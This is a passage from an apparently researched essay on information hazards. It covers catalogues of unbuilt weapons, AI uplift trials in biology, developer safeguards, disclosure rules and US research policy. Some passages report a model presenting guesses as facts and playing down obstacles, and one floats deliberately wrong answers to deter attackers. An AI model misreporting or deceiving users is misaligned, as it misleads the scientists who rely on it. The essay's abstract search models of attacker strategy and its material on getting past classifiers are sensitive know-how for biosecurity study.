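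Sandberg proposed that a technology is objectively evil if it predictably causes a substantial increase in existential risk, or a significant increase in death or suffering, "without commensurate benefits". He admitted that "commensurate" is the difficult word. His test is for judging whether people should build something. Neither he nor Dvorsky tried to answer an attacker's questions, such as whether it would work and who could make it, and a heading as broad as "weaponized pathogens" barely narrows an attacker's search.

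In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom avoided much of the hazard by inventing his examples. The best known is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion using common materials. Physics does not allow this, so readers can consider how a government would have to respond without learning about a real weapon. The drawback is that nobody can develop defences, such as a vaccine or a detector, against an invented technology.

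### The French Red Team

The French defence ministry has tried to benefit from fiction while keeping the most sensitive ideas secret. In 2019 it set up the Red Team, a group of science fiction writers and artists who worked with scientists and military experts to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. The group presented its first results, about pirate nations, in late 2020. The following April, Emmanuel Chiva, who directed the ministry's innovation agency, said that all the new topics were classified. In *French sci-fi writers set out to scare the military establishment*, Sprenger (2021) quotes him as saying, "We don't want to expose our vulnerabilities or give ideas to our opponents."

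The ministry kept only some of the work secret. Université PSL, which helped to run the project, announced scenarios from the first full season in *Red Team Defense* and also lists some from the next. In one of these, disastrous genetic interventions have turned nature into deadly green zones that spread across the battlefield. The scenario describes what such a war might feel like but not how anyone could cause it.

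Sangar (2025), in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, suspects that publication had another purpose. The book of first-season scenarios became a bestseller. In one story, people retreat into isolated virtual communities until the army breaks them up and reunites the country. Sangar argues that such stories portray civilian institutions as helpless and prepare the public to accept a larger political role for the armed forces. If he is right, the ministry may have chosen what to publish partly for its effect on voters. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot compare the published scenarios with the secret ones.

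### Do attackers use them?

At least one attacker has drawn on a novel: Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995, admired *The Turner Diaries*, a racist novel in which the heroes blow up the FBI's headquarters with a truck bomb. He had pages from it in his car when police arrested him. But truck bombs were an old weapon, and the book may have influenced him more by glorifying a cause than by describing a method.

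No attacker is publicly known to have taken the idea for an unbuilt weapon from fiction or from a futurist's list but, as with public warnings, this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Tom Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot crashing an airliner into the US Capitol, and nobody has shown that the planners of the September 2001 attacks knew of it. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, told the commission that investigated the attacks that his awareness of the danger from aircraft owed more to Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings.

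The search model gives a rough idea of how much an official list would add to what writers have already published. Suppose again, with invented figures, that 4 of 1,000 avenues are potent, and that novelists and futurists have together described 800 avenues, including the 4 potent ones.

| What the attacker works through | Average tries to reach a potent avenue |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 avenues | 200 |
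| The 800 in fiction and futurism | 160 |
| The 50 that writers mention most, including 1 potent avenue | 25 or 26 |
| An official list of 20, including all 4 potent avenues | 4 |

An attacker who read the whole literature would save little effort, because writers have described nearly everything. Following the most popular ideas would help more, since popularity is a crude ranking. If the 50 most popular ideas happened to include all 4 potent avenues, the average number of tries needed to find one would fall to about 10, and an official list would add much less. But writers choose dangers that make good plots or striking essays, so popularity is a poor guide to what would work.

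If a novel already describes a technology, there is therefore little reason to hide the bare idea, but this does little to justify publishing an expert judgment that the idea is feasible. Anyone could read about atomic bombs in fiction from 1914, yet Rutherford still dismissed atomic energy in 1933, and governments took little interest until physicists told them in 1939 that a bomb might work. Compilers should be more cautious about an entry that appears nowhere in fiction, because novelists have spent more than a century looking for new ways to destroy the world, and an idea they have all missed is probably not obvious.

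## What changes when AI models can assemble the pieces?

Leaving a dangerous idea unpublished protects people for less time when attackers can use AI models to search for it themselves. Models also make an idea more dangerous to publish if they help people act on it. Both effects look stronger in software and mathematics than in biology, where models are still poor at predicting which new ideas would work.

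A model could help an attacker in four ways. It could retrieve scattered facts, combine them into an idea that nobody has written down, judge which ideas are potent, and guide someone through the practical work. Search engines have made retrieval easy for decades. A catalogue's compilers do the combining and judging, so a model that did both well could replace the catalogue. No responsible catalogue offers practical guidance.

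### Undiscovered public knowledge

The information scientist Don Swanson showed that published papers can jointly imply something that nobody knows. *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson, 1986) compared two sets of medical papers. One set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other reported that blood tends to flow less easily in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them, and a small clinical trial published in 1989 supported his suggestion for some patients.

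*The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) describes literatures that are logically related but "bibliographically noninteractive", because their authors do not cite one another. According to *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, the missing knowledge may be a new conclusion or a refutation that lies unnoticed in papers on another subject. The attack on the encryption method SIKE was similar, because it relied on a published theorem whose relevance cryptographers had overlooked for years.

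Such discoveries used to depend on someone happening to read both literatures. Developers train language models on text from almost every field, so the training data at least includes both.

### Can a model infer what nobody wrote down?

Developers can delete every training document that states a dangerous fact, but other documents may still contain hints. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a missing fact from hints. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a known city and one of five cities with code names. One of the five, "City 50337", was Paris. Every known city in the data was at least 2,000 kilometres from it, so no single statement was enough to identify it. The researchers then asked which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, and the model consistently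 did better than guessing.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in another task, although the larger GPT-4 did better wherever the researchers compared the two. The model also had about 5,000 clues to each city, all in a similar form, whereas hints about an unbuilt weapon would be fewer and scattered among papers that contradict one another.

Treutlein and colleagues did not let the models reason in writing. Current models can search the literature and reason at length, so they no longer depend on what they absorbed in training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. This result and the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are much stronger evidence than City 50337 that models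 can produce ideas nobody has written down. But in these fields a model can check much of its work by calculation, whereas it cannot find out by calculation alone whether a new pathogen it proposes would spread.

### Which ideas would work?

Computers could propose dangerous molecules before chatbots were in wide use. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, and it proposed about 40,000 in under six hours. Nobody made or tested them, so an attacker would still have to search the list for ones that worked.

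Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds that roughly separate carrying out a known idea from finding a new one. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. CB-2 matters more for a catalogue of weapons that do not exist yet.

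Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions for vetted users, treated the model as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2. Outside experts had tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the rare insights of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

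The model was weak at the work a catalogue does for an attacker. It rarely produced novel ideas, and it converged on the same design however people prompted it. It also presented guesses as facts and played down practical obstacles until challenged. Experts tended to catch these errors, but other users carried them into their later work. An attacker who needs a catalogue because they cannot judge ideas alone is therefore badly placed to rely on the model instead.

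The next version was better but still had this weakness. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to solve a difficult problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

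Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have met it. The complaint is fair, because the company is evaluating its own product. The expert panels are also small, so one chemist's score of 0 can change the overall results considerably.

### Can a model guide a novice?

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an aid, such as an AI model, than without it. The first sign of danger that people cite is often a model's own test scores, which do not measure uplift.

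The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, has 279 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories, 172 of which include images. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer selects all the true ones and no others. Experts who could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues, answered about 22 per cent correctly. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent.

The scoring understates what both the experts and the model know. Someone with a 78 per cent chance of being right about each statement would get a six-statement question entirely right about 22 per cent of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22). By the same calculation, a score of 58 per cent corresponds to about 91 per cent on each statement. The model's lead is still large, but it does not mean that experts are wrong about most of virology. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different AI model, notes that the test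 excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 novices, 47 of whom had a scientific or technical background. Some could use several leading models from 2025 as well as the internet, while others had only the internet. Participants did all the tasks on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

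| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5 per cent | 28 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10 per cent | 41 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Long-form virology design task | 58 per cent | 53 per cent | Not tested |

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

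The last row of the table is the most relevant to catalogues. In that task the researchers gave every novice the key scientific paper, and the models' advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models would otherwise have helped by finding the right source, which these novices already had. If so, a catalogue with good references can help a novice about as much as a model does. The evidence is only suggestive, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

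Laboratory work is harder to learn from a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off.

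Four of those 77 people completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had no models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that much of the skill is tacit, since a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. However, more than half of the group without models grew human cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skill.

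The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

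The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attempt harder. But the models were more than a year old by December 2026, and their successors are much more capable. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of a 2026 model.

### How developers rate the risk

Developers have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, some with Claude and some without. The trial did not test laboratory work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections. It later explained that it did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would help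 people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs. The company treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence of the danger. Google DeepMind said in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that its estimates of harm from weapons were highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

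By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had become more definite, saying that Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Ratings are higher for software, where a model can both find a weakness and write the program that exploits it. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### Filters, classifiers and open models

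A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained several small models from scratch after removing text on subjects related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with other safeguards did, and they lost none of the unrelated abilities the researchers measured. But they could still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool supplied it.

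Filtering a model's training data offers limited protection for a catalogue of public facts, because an attacker who can paste in the relevant papers doesn't need the model to remember them. Filtering works better when the important documents are also hard to obtain, and Bloomfield and colleagues proposed Biosecurity Data Levels for this purpose. To remove hints towards a secret entry, a developer would also need to know the entry.

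Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and run classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. These safeguards are hard to apply because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. If one biology conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95 per cent of the malicious conversations and 1 per cent of the rest, it blocks about 1,050 harmless conversations for each malicious one.

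Real classifiers have had this problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking sensitive subjects such as virology. Vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos version. The trade-off between safety and false alarms is not fixed, since OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than an earlier model and refuses fewer harmless ones.

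In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Developers have strengthened their safeguards since then, so the figure is out of date. The researchers suggested that plausible wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because attackers who are refused know to look elsewhere. But wrong answers would also mislead honest scientists and could cause accidents.

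Monitoring can catch people whom a classifier misses. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped to develop biological weapons. Some of the scientists belonged to state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). They already had the training that the novices in the trials lacked. The cases do not show that any of the scientists intended to build a weapon, and Gounder stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily.

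This monitoring does not work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot see what users ask or take the model back, and users can train it to stop refusing. A company's refusals and classifiers therefore keep an idea from attackers only until an open-weight model can supply it. If open models are nine months behind closed ones, those safeguards can give at most about nine months of protection. Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models because it is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after release.

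### What is left for silence to protect?

AI models help attackers find dangerous ideas without the catalogue, so an idea that was obscure when the compilers withheld it may now be easy to think of.

Compilers could test whether an AI model can come up with an entry on its own. They could take a model that has never seen the catalogue, ask it repeatedly for dangerous technologies in the entry's field, and count how often the entry appears. If it appears in half the answers, withholding it would do little to keep it from anyone with a similar model. If it never appears in 300 answers, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent.

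Even if a model produced the entry only 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who asked 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. But the attacker would have to recognize it among 100 suggestions, most of them useless. A biological entry may remain fairly safe for now, even after models can generate it, because they cannot reliably identify it as the one to pursue. An entry about software is less safe, because the attacker can use the model to test each suggestion.

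The test has to use a model without safeguards, since an attacker may have one. The catalogue's compilers should run the model on their own computers so that no outside company has a record of their questions. They would also need to repeat the test whenever a much better model appears, because an entry that passes this year may fail next year.

### A list as a set of prompts

A published catalogue loses some of its value to attackers once models can search on their behalf, but not all of it, as the search example shows. Suppose again that 4 of 1,000 avenues are potent and that a catalogue of 20 includes all 4. A model screens the avenues for the attacker and flags 3 of the 4 potent ones, along with some duds. The attacker then tries the flagged avenues in random order.

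| Help from a model | Average tries without the catalogue | Average tries with it | Chance of success in one try without the catalogue | Chance in one try with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4 | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Wrongly flags 1 dud in 10 | 26 | 1.4 | 3 in 100 | about 2 in 3 |
| Wrongly flags 1 dud in 50 | 6 | 1.1 | about 1 in 7 | about 9 in 10 |

With no model, the catalogue saves the attacker 196 tries. With the better model it saves about 5, so it matters much less to an attacker who can make many attempts, but it matters more to one who gets only a single attempt. A model that mistakes one dud in ten for a workable avenue will pick out about 100 duds from the full set, but only one or two from a list of 20. The compilers and the model each remove duds that the other would have left in. This assumes that they make different mistakes, and a model that learned from the same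 experts may not.

A list also gives an attacker something to ask about. Readers once had to work out for themselves what a brief heading meant, but now they can paste it into a model and ask for an explanation, related work and obstacles. Leaving out technical detail therefore protects less than it used to, particularly if the detail is already in public papers. Compilers may need to withhold or broaden a heading that would have been harmless in 2018, when the National Academies published their list.

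### When help with execution multiplies the danger

In the earlier example, a group with a 1 per cent chance of turning a potent avenue into a weapon had a 2 in 1,000 chance of success with the catalogue. Suppose that the project has five independent steps and that a model makes each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The group's chance of turning a potent avenue into a weapon rises to about 5 per cent, because 1.4 to the fifth power is about 5.4. Its overall chance with the catalogue rises to about 1 in 100, so the unchanged catalogue is now about five times as dangerous.

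The laboratory trial gives only weak support to this calculation. If the effect of help had multiplied across its three core tasks, people with models should have finished nearly three times as often as the others, but they did not. The hardest step may hold everyone back, however much help they get with the other steps. Still, a published entry stays public, so compilers have to consider the help attackers will have in ten years as well as the help available now.

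### Letting defenders search first

Developers can let defenders use a new model before attackers have anything similar, much as Microsoft's researchers helped improve DNA screening before they published their study. Vetted access to Mythos gives some biologists this head start.

The value of the head start depends on how long a defence takes to develop and deploy. If vetted users get a model three months before its release and open-weight models catch up nine months after it, defenders have a year. That is ample time to fix most programs. Manufacturers took about that long to get the first COVID-19 vaccines authorized, with enormous funding. Replacing the world's encryption will take far longer.

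Defenders who search this way also create a hazard catalogue, which includes the model's reasoning and their own questions, and they have to protect all of it. They also have to find every potent avenue, because an attacker needs only one. Mythos 5.1's tendency to converge on the same design made it a poor inventor, but that tendency helps defenders. If attackers use similar models, they will tend to get the same suggestions, so defenders can learn which ones to prepare for by asking first. An attacker with real expertise could still think of something the models missed.

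## How can one decide what to publish?

Compilers should publish a catalogue entry if the warning would prevent more risk than it creates. This rule is hard to apply because estimates of these risks are mostly guesses, and several people may be able to publish the same idea without consulting one another.

### A rule with four estimates

Let P be the chance that the technology in an entry causes a catastrophe if nobody publishes the entry, and d the fraction of that chance that defenders and scientists would remove once warned. Let c be the entry's counterfactual availability, the chance that attackers would come upon the idea anyway. Finally, let q be the added chance of catastrophe if attackers learn an idea they would otherwise have missed. Compilers should publish when:

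P × d > (1 − c) × q

The left side is the risk that the warning removes, and the right side is the risk it adds.

The table applies the rule to an obscure entry, using invented figures. P stays at 0.01 and d at 0.3, while AI models change the other two numbers.

| Situation | c | q | Benefit of publishing | Cost of publishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0030 | 0.0045 | Withhold |
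| AI helps attackers find the idea | 0.63 | 0.005 | 0.0030 | 0.0019 | Publish |
| AI also helps them carry it out | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 | Withhold |

The c of 0.63 comes from the earlier example of an attacker who questions a model 100 times. At that value, withholding the entry protects much less, so publishing becomes worthwhile. But if models also make attackers four times as likely to succeed, each attacker who learns the idea from the catalogue is more dangerous, and the compilers should again withhold the entry.

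Under the rule, publishing is worthwhile only if warned defenders and scientists could remove more than a certain share of the risk. That threshold is 45 per cent in the first row, about 19 per cent in the second and 74 per cent in the third. Compilers who can't estimate d may still be able to judge whether it is above or below one of these figures.

The third decision is less certain, because P includes attackers who find the idea without the publication and so cannot stay at 0.01 while AI helps them. These attackers contribute c × q, which is 0.0005 in the first row and 0.0126 in the third. If the remaining 0.0095, from accidents and other causes, does not change, P in the third row is about 0.022 and the benefit of publishing is about 0.0066, just below the cost. If the defenders' preparations also stop 30 per cent of the attacks that publication prompts, the cost falls to about 0.0052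 and the compilers should publish. The same corrections do not change the first two decisions.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows P or q to within a factor of two. An expert who puts q at 0.005 may think 0.0005 and 0.05 are just as likely. The rule uses the average of the three, which is 0.0185, nearly four times the expert's middle guess. In the first row, this raises the expected harm of publishing from 0.0045 to about 0.017. Lewis and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. However, if P could also be ten times higher or lower, the benefit rises in the same proportion, to about 0.011, so uncertainty about both P and q does not by itself favour silence.

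A better reason for caution is that compilers cannot take back what they publish. Suppose publishing an entry is equally likely to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.004 or to raise it by 0.003. On average, publishing lowers the chance by 0.0005, so under the rule they should publish. But suppose a year of study would show which effect publishing would have, and the delay would reduce any benefit by a tenth. The compilers would then publish only if the study showed that publishing would lower the chance. Waiting would therefore lower it by 0.0018 on average, more than three times as much as publishing at once.

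Delaying publication is pointless if the compilers will learn nothing in the meantime. It can also do permanent harm. For example, nobody can take back encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded.

The rule also applies to each entry separately, but two entries that are harmless alone may be dangerous together, and one defence can protect against several threats. If a city has already installed air filters because of one published entry, a second entry about another airborne germ may add little protection while still giving attackers an idea.

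Finally, compilers have options besides publishing and staying silent. In the first row, publishing causes a net harm of 0.0015. Suppose the compilers instead brief a few hundred specialists, who can remove 20 per cent of the risk, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the idea leaks. The benefit is 0.0020 and the harm about 0.0005, so the briefing is better than publishing or staying silent. Compilers should therefore estimate the benefit and harm of every form of release and choose the one with the largest net benefit.

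### When ten people can each publish

Suppose ten scientists know of an idea that nobody should publish, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that somebody publishes is about 40 per cent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if everyone wants only the common good, because whoever is most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them.

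Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explained in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The figure of 40 per cent assumes that the scientists make their mistakes independently. If they trained together and reason alike, the true chance is between 5 and 40 per cent.

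An earlier version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had one or two dozen European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many people could have released rabbits there, but it took only one who thought they would do little harm, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The paper's other historical example is the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*, though the paper says it may be too soon to tell whether publishing it was a mistake.

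Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. The simplest way is to talk to the others first, but discussing an information hazard may itself spread the idea. People can also demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever they estimate a benefit above zero. If four people could act, each should act only if their estimate exceeds zero by at least the typical error in such estimates. People can also accept the decision of the group or an institution, even if they still disagree with it.

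*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that a rational decision-maker would allow for the unilateralist's curse, though people often treat it as a flaw that affects everyone. If nine equally reliable colleagues have studied the same idea and decided not to publish it, a tenth who wants to publish should conclude that doing so is almost certainly a mistake. This holds only if the nine did study the idea. Most biologists had hardly thought about the dangers of mirror bacteria, so their silence was no reason for Kevin Esvelt to keep quiet.

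### Needless silence

Letting any one person block publication can also lead to too much caution. If ten reviewers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a useful warning, and a single objection blocks it, the warning has a 40 per cent chance of never appearing. Bostrom and colleagues treated this as the same problem in reverse.

If three of the ten had to approve, the same error rates would give about a 1 per cent chance of publishing a harmful entry and practically no chance of blocking a useful one. But such a vote works only if nobody can ignore the result and publish anyway.

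*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without society's consent, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule, but a weaker one to applying it to a hazard catalogue. Few of the people who acted alone in the past could have caused a global catastrophe, so their record is weak evidence about decisions that could.

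The harm from silence is also easy to overlook. Notes on information hazards compiled by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to improve the long-term future, summarize an essay on how secrecy damages organisations. Outsiders can't point out mistakes, and insiders have less reason to make decisions they could justify in public. This damage builds up slowly, so an organisation may keep its secrets long after they stop being useful. The notes also mention a survey of people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, in which a few respondents thought that certain groups were far more cautious about information hazards than experts considered necessary.

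### Published procedures

Lewis and colleagues proposed three principles. Researchers should predict which work is likely to produce hazardous information before they do it, assess how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. The second principle is essentially the comparison in the rule. The third makes people look for alternatives to full publication. Lewis and colleagues applied these principles to the mousepox result and thought the case for disclosure might have to meet a higher standard than for the botulinum toxin, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could threaten civilization.

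The heuristic from Convergence Analysis, as Nonlinear summarizes it, is quicker to use. People first judge the information's potency, meaning how large an effect it could have. If potency is low, they can share the information freely. If it is high, they consider how few others have the information or will soon work it out. They think about controlling the information itself if it is rare, and try to control how people use it if it is common, for example by outlawing a weapon it makes possible.

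The heuristic and the rule give different answers for the third row of the table. The idea there is potent but no longer rare, so someone using the heuristic would turn to controls on building the weapon, while someone using the uncorrected rule would still lean towards withholding the entry. It makes sense to do both, because attackers have a 37 per cent chance of missing the idea if nobody publishes it. The heuristic's two main questions also leave out how much a warning would help defenders, which was the main reason to publish on mirror bacteria.

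Esvelt, who left some citations out of his 2018 article on horsepox for safety reasons, is stricter. According to Nonlinear's notes, he advises people not to try to think up new catastrophic biological threats at all, and suggests they use imaginary technologies to persuade sceptics that some knowledge is not worth having. A compiler who followed the first piece of advice could not produce much of a hazard catalogue. Florian Dorner, commenting on the notes, thought it was good advice for most people but warned that defenders could have enormous blind spots if only attackers thought about such threats. A reasonable compromise is to let a few people search for new threats under strict controls and discourage everyone else.

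The most detailed procedure comes from *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. Researchers fill in a short form when they propose a project, answer 16 further questions within eight weeks of starting, and repeat both before publishing. They score the likelihood and the impact of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation. For a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2, for example, the recommendation is to go ahead with the project but publish the results without the methods or sensitive data.

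The working paper warns that the grid is least reliable for small probabilities, because a 0.01 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance can fall in the same row. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the expected deaths are 10,000 at the lower probability and a million at the higher. Most entries in a catalogue of unbuilt technologies are unlikely but extremely severe, so compilers would often need to calculate the expected harm directly, as the working paper recommends for such cases.

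### Who decides in practice

The person who has an idea usually decides first whether to publish it. Scientists may then have to persuade an employer, a funder and a journal. According to Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, a group of 32 journal editors urged scientists and other editors in February 2003 to withhold data that could help someone develop biological weapons. The group also wanted papers to contain enough detail for others to verify the findings, which can conflict with withholding data.

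A US policy combining earlier rules on risky biology was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House ordered that it be replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

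The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily, and that could seriously harm society. Creating mirror organisms counts as such work, and the harm to society could include an information hazard. The policy would probably have barred federal money for the bird flu experiments, so officials would never have had to decide whether to publish the mutations. This follows the first principle of Lewis and colleagues, to act before the hazardous information exists.

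Researchers judge their own proposals first and must state in writing whether the work might be dangerous. If it might, a committee of at least five people at their institution assesses it with them. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said posed no danger. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

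Journals have no such duties, though the policy suggests that they consider special review procedures for risky papers. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal office for health emergencies, says the policy aims at "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" but is not meant to stop researchers from publishing.

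The ban mostly leaves out two large areas, privately funded research and purely computational work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a government working group will consider what to do about the first. The policy does not prohibit computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Instead, a group of federal agencies will monitor the combination of AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy applies once somebody proposes to make a dangerous computer-designed agent. This may be too late for a data hazard, because the design itself could be what an attacker needs.

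Scientists disagree about how the policy will work. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the paper by Lewis and colleagues, believes the government intends it to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

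The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, but neither appears to be public yet. Work that the National Institutes of Health has identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains on hold until the agency sets its own requirements (NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*).

A hazard catalogue compiled from interviews and published papers would probably not be subject to these reviews, because the definition of dangerous research covers only work with a biological agent. The policy directs research institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but gives no guidance on recognizing such information in a list of ideas. University researchers compiling a catalogue would therefore have to arrange their own review. RAND's procedure is one model, although its outside experts only advise and the organisation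 that wants to publish makes the final decision.
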